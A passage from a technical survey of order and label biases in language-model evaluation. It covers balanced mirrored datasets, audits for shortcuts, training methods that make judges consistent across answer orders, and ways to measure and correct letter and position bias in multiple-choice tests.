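| RoBERTa | Half of balanced (500) | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

Balancing cut BERT's advantage on questions with cues from 12 points to 0.3, mostly by lowering accuracy on those questions. Accuracy on questions without cues rose by 2.5 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation between runs with the original set, and by only 0.9 when the number of training questions was equal. RoBERTa's corresponding gain of 3.7 points almost vanished with equal numbers. The evidence is therefore stronger that mirroring stops a model from using cues than that it improves the model's reasoning. The equal-size comparison puts mirroring at some disadvantage, though, because mirrored questions share their alternatives and so contain less variety.

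BERT's overall score fell by two points because the test set still contained the cues. A developer who compared only the overall scores would have kept the unbalanced training set.

A small number of mirrored questions may be enough. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021) trained RoBERTa in short rounds on 450 original questions and corrected it after each round based on its errors on a batch from 100 balanced questions. The model scored 92.6% on questions with cues and 89.7% on those without. Training on all 1,000 balanced questions instead gave 90.0% and 88.1%.

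A language model can also write the mirrored versions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a model to make the smallest change to a premise that gives it a chosen new relation to the same hypothesis. Someone should check a sample of the results, as with machine-written reversals of facts.

An author who can't rewrite the question can look for existing pairs that break the pattern. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) trains a model to compare two solutions to a problem. It randomly swaps the order of the solutions and adds pairs in which a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong, which makes "the larger model wins" a less reliable rule.

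### Errors that survive balancing

A set can be even overall while every topic in it is skewed, as in these invented counts of supplier questions.

| Topic | "Keep" is correct | "Switch" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Metal parts | 400 | 100 |
| Packaging | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

A model that always recommends keeping the supplier of metal parts and switching the supplier of packaging would score 80%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a similar link in AFTraj, which tests whether a model can find the error in a failed run by an AI agent. Researchers had planted every error in its coding tasks, while most of the errors in its agentic tasks had occurred naturally. A model that is good at spotting planted errors would therefore appear to be good at coding.

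Splitting the data can also undo the balance. If one version of a pair is in the training set and its swap is in the test set, a model can get the second right by remembering which supplier won. The same problem occurs in brain research, where *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) reports that all the models examined scored higher when stimuli could repeat between training and test data. With a mirrored pair, remembering the winner instead gives the wrong answer. Keeping each pair together on one side of the split prevents both problems, and Kavumba and colleagues did this when they set aside part of their training data for validation.

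Even when each pair is kept whole, the separate parts of the dataset can be uneven. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two conditions, A and B, in four runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second, whatever the condition, so a classifier should not be able to tell A from B.

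The researcher trains the classifier on three runs, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this for each run. When the test run has A first, two of the three training runs have B first. The classifier learns that A usually goes with 20, so it gets both trials of the test run wrong. The same happens for every run, so its accuracy is 0% instead of 50%. Choosing the order of each run at random gives 50% on average, but any single experiment gives 0%, 75% or 100%. Görgen and colleagues got exactly 50% every time by making each test set contain one run of each order. For a dataset of pairs, this means balancing the training and test sets separately.

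Some reversals are unnatural or false. Reversing an instruction to turn a draft into its revision produces an instruction to make a text worse. A reversal that says a firm bought from supplier Y for ten years is false if Y was founded this year. Deleting only the bad reversals brings back the original imbalance, so the author should remove both versions or find another pair on the same topic that naturally runs the other way.

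Finally, extra versions of a pair do not count as independent examples. If k pairs each appear in m versions, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same pair, the set is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 1,000 pairs in all eight cells and a correlation of 0.5, the 8,000 prompts are worth about 1,780. Xu and Gao allow for this by calculating their margins of error from groups of records that share a task.

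### Auditing the finished set

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes an audit that trains and tests a new model on only part of each example. For a dataset of pairs, four separate classifiers should each receive only one part: the display order, the labels, the roles, or the text of a single item.

On a balanced set, the classifiers for order, label and role should each score 50%. With n independent test pairs, chance alone will keep about 95% of the scores within

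$$50\% \pm \frac{98\%}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For 1,000 pairs the range is 46.9% to 53.1%, and for 200 it is 43.1% to 56.9%. A score well below the range is also a warning, since it can mean that the training and test sets are unbalanced in opposite directions. If every test pair appears in both orders, a classifier that receives only the order is right once per pair and must score exactly 50%, so any other result points to a mistake in the data.

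A classifier that receives only one item from each pair should score 50% if the set consists entirely of mirrored instances, because each item is right once and wrong once. In other sets, it may score higher for legitimate reasons. For example, a very cheap offer is probably the better one, and a classifier can learn this without receiving the other offer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) makes a similar point about models that answer correctly from the options alone. Some exploit flaws in the options, but others infer the missing question, which takes skill.

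The result also depends on how the auditor runs the test. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives three strong models the options without the question and flags an item if most of them answer correctly, because any one model gives noisier results. But prompted models may miss patterns that a trained classifier finds. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on its predecessor, HellaSwag, while a classifier trained on the options scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). On MMMU Pro, which has ten-option questions about images, a trained classifier scored 51% without the image or the question.

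To find the cause of a high score, the auditor can check single words. If a word appears in only one of the two items in n questions, and that item is correct in a share p̂ of them, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where p₀ is the share expected by chance, here 0.5. If "also" appears in one item in 64 questions and that item is correct in 42, z is 2.5. This would be notable for a word the auditor had suspected, but among 1,000 words about 12 would deviate that much by chance. Shinoda and colleagues ranked words in this way for RACE, a four-option reading test, and found that "and" was the most predictive.

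A dataset can pass these audits and still contain shortcuts. Feng and colleagues hid a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that neither word alone helped predict the answer but the two together determined it. Classifiers that received only the premise or only the hypothesis could do no better than chance. They found a milder case in SNLI, a real inference dataset. A classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise, which looks useless to a person, raised this to 74.6%.

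The supplier set could have the same problem. Suppose two writers each write half the questions. One always puts "A" first and writes questions in which the firm should keep its supplier, while the other always puts "B" first and writes questions in which it should switch. If the current supplier comes first in half of each writer's questions, a classifier that receives only one or two of order, label and role scores 50%, but one that receives all three features scores 100%. The audit should therefore include a classifier that receives all the assigned features. Dividing the "keep" questions evenly among the cells, and doing the same with the "switch" questions, prevents the problem.

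Some tests ask a model to find the faulty step in an agent's failed run, and recent audits have found that a step's position is often a strong clue to the answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares rules that use only position on 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. In τ-bench, repeating the run confirmed a decisive error in only 11.1% of failures, and the rest were labelled by convention. Where few failures have a decisive error, the labelled step is nearly always the one at which the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is almost always right. When only confirmed errors were counted, the accuracy of the position-only rules fell close to chance.

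In one part of the benchmark Who&When Pro, the way the developers planted errors left the agent's later steps without any written reasoning. Xu and Gao found that choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the whole run. An audit that checked only position would have missed this shortcut, because always choosing the last or second-to-last step was right in only 2 of 311 runs.

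The test for whether models were using this cue was to add plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points, so it had hardly relied on the cue. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 points.

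## Training a model to answer alike in both orders

Printing every pair in both orders balances a training set, but ordinary training then treats the two versions as unrelated examples. Take a judge, a model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Let p₁ be its probability of picking the better answer when that answer comes first, and p₂ the same probability when it comes second. The training loss for the pair is

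$$-\log p_1 - \log p_2.$$

Each term of the loss depends on only one order, so none compares the two. A judge with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in the two orders has a loss of 0.80, the same as a judge with 0.67 in both, although only the first has a position bias.

Duplication still discourages a fixed preference for one position, because the judge loses more from it in one order than it gains in the other. A judge that learned to be right every time would also be consistent, so the difficulty is with pairs that a judge cannot reliably tell apart. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that consistency fell as the tasks got harder.

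In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama judge on 22,000 pairs, once with each pair in a single random order and once with each pair in both orders. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs, the judge's choice changed with the order on 36.7% of pairs after single-order training and 36.8% after training on both orders. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, training on both orders lowered this share from 32.9% to 27.7%.

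### Consistency is not enough

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders every time and still be useless. The table compares four judges that ignore answer quality, on pairs where the longer answer is better half the time. Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Average accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over all prompts, counting a tie as half correct.

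| Judge | Position consistency | Position-consistent accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declares a tie | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Position-consistent accuracy exposes the judge that always declares a tie, but it gives the one that always picks the longer answer twice the score of a random guesser. Average accuracy shows that neither can judge. If a judge never declares a tie, every inconsistent pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so

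$$\text{average accuracy} = \text{position-consistent accuracy} + \frac{1 - \text{position consistency}}{2}.$$

This makes it possible to work out from published results whether a method improved the judge's verdicts or only made them agree.

### A penalty in the loss

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, add a term to the loss that compares the two orders. Their model answers "yes" or "no" to whether one answer is better than another, and its verdicts then serve as rewards for training a second model. Both orders of a pair go into the same training batch. Let pᵢ be the probability of "yes" when the question asks whether answer y is better than answer z, and qᵢ the probability of "no" when it asks whether z is better than y. Both are the model's probability that y wins, so they should be equal. The loss is

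$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \zeta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - q_i)^2,$$

where L<sub>ce</sub> is the usual cross-entropy loss for the right word and ζ is 0.1.

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, compared with an average cross-entropy of 0.40. The biased judge now has a slightly higher loss than the one with 0.67 in both orders, which has no penalty. Xu, Zuo and colleagues keep the weight small so that some difference between positions can remain. Swapping the answers in their question also changes which one is the subject of the comparison and changes the correct word from "yes" to "no", so the penalty acts on position, direction and any preference for the word "yes" at once.

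After training on 261,760 human comparisons, the model was right on 68.3% of familiar pairs in one order and 68.4% in the other. On unfamiliar prompts, the two figures were 74.4% and 70.5%. Even with equal accuracy in both orders, the model's verdicts could disagree, since it could be wrong about different pairs in each. Xu, Zuo and colleagues do not report position consistency or compare their model with one trained on duplicated data without the penalty, so how much the penalty helps is unknown.

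It needs little more computation than duplication does, because it reuses probabilities that training already computes. But it is hard to apply to a judge that writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final word then depends on that reasoning.

### A reward for being right twice

Reinforcement learning suits judges that reason before giving a verdict, because it can reward the verdict regardless of the reasoning. This requires pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For mathematics problems, Whitehouse and colleagues paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For ordinary chat requests, they had a model alter the request and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse response to the original request.

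Their verdict consistency reward gives each verdict 1 point if the judge is right in both orders, and nothing otherwise. If the judge is right with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other, and the two verdicts are independent, it earns both points with probability p₁p₂. That probability is 0.45 for a judge that is right with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, and 0.49 for a judge with 0.7 in both. Rewarding each verdict separately would give either judge 1.4 points on average. Because an improvement in one order is multiplied by the probability in the other, the judge gains most by improving in its weaker order.

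The table compares this reward with duplicated data alone. It also includes "pointwise" judges, which score each answer separately. The average accuracies are calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips or ties | PPE: average accuracy | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties | JudgeBench: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
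| 8B, one order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 58.0% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 53.9% |
| 8B, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% | 57.3% |
| 8B, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.5% |
| 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| 70B, both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.8% |
| 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

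On PPE, the reward made the verdicts agree much more often than duplication did, but average accuracy fell by half a point. The gain on JudgeBench was about 12 pairs. The judge's accuracy there still differed by 12 points between the two orders, and the order that had been easier was now harder. The reward uses the same prompts as duplication, so its main extra requirement is processing both orders of a pair together during training. However, J1's main results come from the versions trained on both orders without the reward.

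### Comparing responses across orders

J1 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the two orders of a pair are separate prompts, they form separate groups. A judge that always picks the first answer is right every time in one group and wrong every time in the other. The rewards within each group are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

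Xu, Zhou and colleagues address this with EIS-GRPO (short for "equivalent initial state"). For a response with reward R, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{both}}}{\text{sd}_{\text{both}}} + \frac{R - \text{mean}_{\text{own}}}{\text{sd}_{\text{own}}},$$

where "both" refers to the responses in both orders and "own" to those in the same order. Suppose the judge writes four responses in each order and gets 1 point for a right verdict. It is right four times when the better answer comes first, but only once when it comes second.

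| Comparison group | Right, better answer first | Right, better answer second | Wrong, better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own order only | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Both orders together | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Sum of the two (EIS-GRPO) | 0.77 | 2.51 | −1.87 |

If the advantage is computed only against an average shared by both orders, the one correct verdict in the difficult order gets no more credit than each of the four correct verdicts in the easy order. Adding an advantage computed within each order gives that verdict more credit.

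Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained an existing seven-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions. The table shows results on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs they built. The last column is again calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Relative time | Right in both orders | Position consistency | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.7% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
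| One order per pair, labels balanced | 1 | 41.3% | 75.5% | 53.6% |
| Duplicated pairs, 16 responses each | 1 | 38.8% | 71.6% | 53.0% |
| Duplicated pairs, 32 responses each | 2 | 42.0% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| Shared average only | 1 | 38.0% | 68.6% | 53.7% |
| EIS-GRPO | 1 | 45.0% | 80.5% | 54.8% |

EIS-GRPO outperformed duplication with half the training time. On JudgeBench, the judge trained with EIS-GRPO was right in both orders on 56.9% of pairs, with 81.1% consistency, compared with 51.7% and 77.7% for the longer duplicated run. But average accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench barely changed with any method. Most of the improvement came from pairs that the judge had previously gotten right in only one order. After EIS-GRPO training, the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 7.4 points, and the share it got wrong in both rose by 4.6 points.

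*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses only the shared average but adds a reward for agreement. The method pairs each response in one order with a response in the other. Each response gains 1 point if the two choose the same answer and loses 1 if they don't, whether or not the answer is right. Each also gains 1 point if its own answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The total rewards for a pair, leaving out small adjustments for length and format, are as follows:

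| Reward rule | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each verdict separately | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| J1's consistency reward | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Under the last rule, a judge scores higher for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. A judge that cannot tell which answer is better should therefore pick the longer one every time, which scores 2 points on average if length is uninformative, whereas always picking the first answer scores −2. The reward could thus replace a position bias with a length bias. The length bias is harder to notice, because users can at least see that a judge is unsure when its verdict changes with the order.

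Zheng and colleagues use ordinary GRPO as their baseline, with the same reordered prompts and training budget. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, their method raised position consistency by 2.1 to 7.4 points on four judging benchmarks, and position-consistent accuracy (the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders) by 0.8 to 6.3 points. The accuracy gain was smallest on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Consistency there rose from 76.9% to 82.7%, but position-consistent accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%, so nearly all the new agreement was on wrong answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was already more consistent, and its consistency rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

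The two studies got different results with the shared average. In J4R, using it alone removed almost all the benefit of training. Zheng and colleagues found that, without the agreement reward, it raised consistency on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, from 80.6% to 84.2%. The studies used different models, data and rewards, so it is unclear why their results differ.

For multiple-choice questions, permutation-aware GRPO compares responses across the four rotations of the options and the reverse of the original order. Rotation mostly preserves which option follows which, and the reverse order changes this. On one test, the model's most common answer was correct for 75% of questions with these five orders and 77% with all 24, which took almost five times as much computation.

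### Results without a link between the orders

Training on a large dataset may work as well as these methods. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the FARE judges on 2.5 million examples, about a third of them pairs. For each example, the judge writes four responses and is then fine-tuned on one that reaches the right verdict. FARE-8B was right in both orders on 55.7% of JudgeBench pairs, close to J4R's 56.9%. On ReasoningJudgeBench it was right in both orders on 51.1% of pairs, compared with 45.0% for J4R. FARE-20B reached 64.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 60.0% for J1's 70B judge.

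These results do not show that more data alone makes a judge more consistent. The FARE judges started from different models, and the 20B judge's starting model already scored 59.4% on JudgeBench. Position-consistent accuracy also rises when a judge simply gets better at judging. A direct test would be to train one model on increasing amounts of the same data and report position consistency separately from accuracy.

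Rewarding agreement can also help when the reward doesn't depend on order. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges without human labels, rewarding verdicts that matched the judge's own majority across repeated responses and earlier rounds of training. On JudgeBench, their four-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 56.1% of pairs, compared with 51.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning with labels. For an eight-billion-parameter judge, the difference was only 1.5 points, or about five pairs. Some of the inconsistency between orders may therefore come from general instability in the judge's verdicts rather than position.

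### Scoring each answer alone

A pointwise judge reads and scores one answer at a time, so order cannot affect the result. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one using the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score on a scale from 0 to 10.

At eight billion parameters, this judge beat the best pairwise judge on position-consistent accuracy by 9.9 points on PPE and 12.3 on JudgeBench. At 70 billion, it was 3.8 points ahead on PPE and level on JudgeBench. However, the measure favours pointwise judges. A pairwise judge that guesses has to guess right in both orders, so it averages 25%. A pointwise judge that gives random scores without ties averages 50%, because the same two scores count for both orders.

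Average accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it also shows what the judge loses by never seeing the answers side by side. By this measure, the smaller pointwise judge matched the pairwise judges on PPE and beat them on JudgeBench, but the larger one was behind on both. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that scores for good and bad answers were closer together when the judge read the answers separately. Xu, Zuo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for direct comparison. Their pairwise model, with its two orders averaged, was right on 69.5% of familiar pairs, and a pointwise model on 65.8%. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%.

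Pointwise judging takes much less compute when there are many answers. Ranking ten answers takes ten scores, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 verdicts. The J1 pointwise judge wrote 300 to 400 tokens for each score, compared with about 500 for a pairwise verdict. The pointwise judge's main weakness is that it can give two answers the same score. These ties become rarer if it scores each answer several times and averages the results.

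### Reading the options in parallel

A model can also be designed to read both options in one prompt without treating either as the first. In a standard model, tokens in the second option can attend to tokens in the first, but not the reverse, and every token carries information about its position. Zheng and colleagues cite two designs, PINE and RoToR, that change which tokens can attend to which, or change the position numbers assigned to tokens.

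In the simplest design of this kind, each option can attend to the question but not to the other option, and both start from the same position number. The text after them can attend to both. Swapping the options then doesn't change the calculation, so each option has the same probability of being chosen in both orders, however badly the model judges. Since a consistency score can't show how well such a model judges, it is more useful to compare its average accuracy with that of the same model reading normally. It may do worse, because the options can't attend to each other and the model learned from text in an ordinary layout. The method needs no duplicated training data, but it requires access to the model's internals.

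The guarantee holds only if each option keeps its label, since relettering the options from the top can bring back label bias.

Training on swaps has a similar limit, since a model can be less consistent on kinds of swaps it wasn't trained on. Zheng and colleagues trained their model on reordered prompts in which the labels stayed in position, so each answer that moved also changed its label. On PreferenceBench, a set of paired answers with written criteria, the model's consistency was 87.2% for swaps of this kind, but 66.9% when only the order changed and 62.8% when only the labels changed. A training set that varies order and labels independently, like the eight cells of the supplier question, would cover both kinds of change.

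## Measuring order effects in multiple-choice tests

Many knowledge tests for language models have four or more options per question and one correct answer. The usual prompt contains the question, then the options on separate lines lettered from "A", and ends with "Answer:". When the tester reorders the options, the letters normally stay on their lines, so an option's position and label change together.

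One way to read the model's answer is to compare the probabilities it gives each letter as the next token and take the highest. This needs a single pass through the model and shows how close the other options came. But the letters may not account for all the probability. In two small Qwen3 models, the four letters together received 79% and 73% of it (Khan, L and Misri, 2026, *Bits or permutations?*). Companies that sell access to their models also rarely reveal these probabilities (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026, *GYROval*).

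The other way is to let the model write a reply and have a program search it for a letter. This works even when the model reasons before answering, but some replies contain no usable answer. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) therefore reports accuracy both over all questions and over only those with a usable answer.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example of an order effect. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. With the options in the order heat, light, solar, electrical, it correctly answered "A". When Ok and colleagues rotated the options so that "heat" moved to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered "A", which now meant electrical, solar and light respectively. A question flips if the chosen option changes with the order, so this one flips even though the letter never changes. The flip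 rate is the share of questions that flip.

The two readouts give different results when the tester combines the four orders. Counting the written letters produces a four-way tie, because each option gets one vote. Adding up the probabilities gives the right answer, "heat", which still had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the three rotated orders, a total of 1.20. Each other option had a high probability only when it was at "A" (0.56, 0.56 and 0.68).

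### Early findings

In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the options changed models' scores by 13% to 75%. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, the lab's own account of the study, describes each change as the gap between the lowest and highest accuracy that "oracle reordering" can reach. Oracle reordering uses the right answer to choose the worst or best order for each question separately. The gap is therefore the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. It can be large even when every fixed order gives the same overall score, so it does not measure how much an ordinary shuffle would change a score.

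The gap was smaller where models performed better, but adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably reduce it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that answers change when a model is unsure which of its leading options is right. Ok and colleagues later found good evidence for this in 41 models. They measured the difference in probability between a model's top two options in one order, and it separated questions whose answers changed with the order from those whose answers did not, with a median AUROC of 0.85. The median was still 0.76 among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the difference in probability does more than identify the questions a model gets right.

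In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues examined which answer letters models choose most often. Didenko and colleagues give the figures for a balanced sample of 1,000 questions, where an even spread would be 25% for each letter. LLaMA-30B chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose "C" most often, at 32.3%.

### Label or position

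The letter "A" always labelled the first option, so these counts do not show which of the two LLaMA-30B favoured. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effects of letter and position by changing the prompt in two ways. They measured how each change affected RStd, the standard deviation of a model's accuracies when questions are grouped by the letter of the right answer.

The researchers first shuffled the letters, so that the lines might read B, D, A, C from the top. If a model favours certain lines rather than certain letters, this should even out its accuracy across letters, because each letter now appears on every line. Shuffling made little difference. They then removed the letters and scored the text of the options instead. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, RStd fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. They concluded that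 label bias was the larger cause of the uneven accuracy.

The second change is less controlled than the first, because it also changes the task from choosing a letter to choosing a text. The change lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on a test of common sense. The 13.7 remaining in Falcon is more than twice GPT-3.5's figure with letters, so labels cannot fully explain the effect in Falcon.

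The order of options can affect a model's answers even when the options have no letter labels. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya, a small network that assigns a probability to each written option and uses no letters. Over 24 random orders of 12 options, its answer changed on 31% of questions. Fine-tuning on shuffled options reduced this to 11%, and a version that reads the options in parallel never changed its answer. Laya is not a chat model, so the result does not show how large the position effect is in chat models.

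The dispute matters most when choosing a remedy. Removing the letters can help only with label bias, while averaging over orders that place each option on each lettered line counteracts both label bias and position bias. To find out which bias a particular model has, testers need to vary the letters and lines separately, as in *MM-SystemOneBias*.

### How one bias score combines two faults

A common bias score is the standard deviation of the letter rates, which are the shares of answers that go to each letter. Ok and colleagues show that under balanced orders, this score is the product of two quantities that can be computed without knowing the right answers.

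Suppose each question has k options and appears in all k rotations, so that every option takes every letter once. If a question does not flip, the model chooses the same option each time, and that option is at a different letter each time. Its k answers fall once on each letter. Only flipping questions can make the letter rates uneven. Let F be the flip rate and q(l) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter l. The rate of letter l over all questions is then

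$$r(l) = \frac{1-F}{k} + F\,q(l).$$

Subtracting the even share, 1/k, from both sides gives

$$r(l) - \frac{1}{k} = F\left[q(l) - \frac{1}{k}\right].$$

Every letter's distance from the even share is F times what it is among flipping questions alone, so the standard deviation is too:

$$\text{sd}(r) = F \times \text{sd}(q).$$

An invented model has a flip rate of 0.2 on questions with four options. Among the flipping questions, the letter shares are 0.55 for "A" and 0.15 for each of the others. The stable questions add 0.8/4 = 0.2 to each letter's overall share. The flipping questions add 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 to the share of "A" and 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to each of the others. The spread is 0.173 among the flipping questions and 0.035 overall. The table compares this model with another invented one.

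| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Letter shares among flipping questions | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.325, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225 |
| Spread among flipping questions | 0.173 | 0.043 |
| Letter rates over all questions | 0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 |
| Overall spread | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The first model seldom changes its answer, but strongly favours "A" when it does. The second changes its answer on four questions out of five and favours "A" only slightly. Both models choose each letter equally often, so no score based on those rates can distinguish them.

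Among real models, Qwen2.5-72B on PIQA (a two-option test about everyday physical tasks) and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA (a test of logical reasoning) also have nearly the same overall spread from opposite combinations of the two factors. When Ok and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, the overall spread and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six clear cases.

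A flip rate alone is not enough either, because it doesn't show which positions the changed answers move to. A model that never flips has no position bias, but *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that a model can be sensitive to order without having an overall position bias. Its position preferences may differ from question to question and cancel out.

RStd splits in a similar way. Let S be the share of questions a model gets right in every order, and h(l) its accuracy on flipping questions when the right answer is at letter l. Its accuracy with every right answer at l is

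$$A(l) = S + F\,h(l).$$

The difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter is therefore F times the difference in h. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* measures these accuracies directly by placing every right answer at "A", then at "B", and so on.

The equations are exact only if each option appears under each letter equally often. With four random orders per question, the overall spread typically differed from the product of the two factors by about a sixth.

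### Remedies, step by step

Full permutation presents a question with its options in every possible order, converts each answer letter back to the option it stood for, and takes the option with the most votes or the highest average probability. Testers usually prefer cyclic rotation, which does the same with only k orders for k options. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test about genes, uses cyclic rotation to turn 2,710 questions into 9,010 prompts.

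Rotating the options often raises accuracy. On MMLU, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues gained 4.9 points from four rotations and lowered RStd by 8.7. Khan and colleagues averaged probabilities over four rotations and gained 5.3 points with their smaller Qwen3 model and 3.8 with the larger one. They then did the same with the four rotations of the reversed list. The two averaged answers still disagreed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, compared with 42% and 28% for two single orders. The test needs this second set of orders because a vote over a fixed set returns one answer per question, so its flip rate on that set is zero by construction.

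PriDe, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues introduced, estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it. The method assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to

$$b(l) \times c(\text{option at } l),$$

where b is the preference for the letter and c is the support for the option's content. It has four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and present each in all k rotations.
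2. For each of these questions, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that each letter received. Every letter has held every option once, so the content contributes the same factor to each letter, and only b remains after rescaling.
3. Average b over these questions.
4. Present each remaining question once, divide its letter probabilities by b, and choose the letter with the highest result.

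Suppose b is 0.4 for "A" and 0.2 for each other letter, and a new question gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. Dividing each probability by b for that letter gives 1.0, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so the answer changes from "A" to "B". For 1,000 four-option questions, PriDe uses 200 prompts for the first 50 questions and 950 for the rest, a total of 1,150, compared with 4,000 for rotating the options in every question. However, it requires access to the probabilities.

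The reversal product uses two prompts per answer, one with the options in a given order and one with them reversed. For each option, the tester multiplies its two probabilities, then chooses the option with the largest product. With four options, an option at "A" in one prompt is at "D" in the other, so the preferences for "A" and "D" combine, as do those for "B" and "C". This fully cancels a steady decline in preference from "A" to "D" but leaves a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones unchanged.

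Ok and colleagues compared these methods on tests with at least three options. The table shows averages over models and tests. "Range" is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy when the right answer is placed at different letters, and "rank changes" is the share of model pairs whose ranking depends on which rotation the tester used.

| Method | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Range | Rank changes | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
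|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

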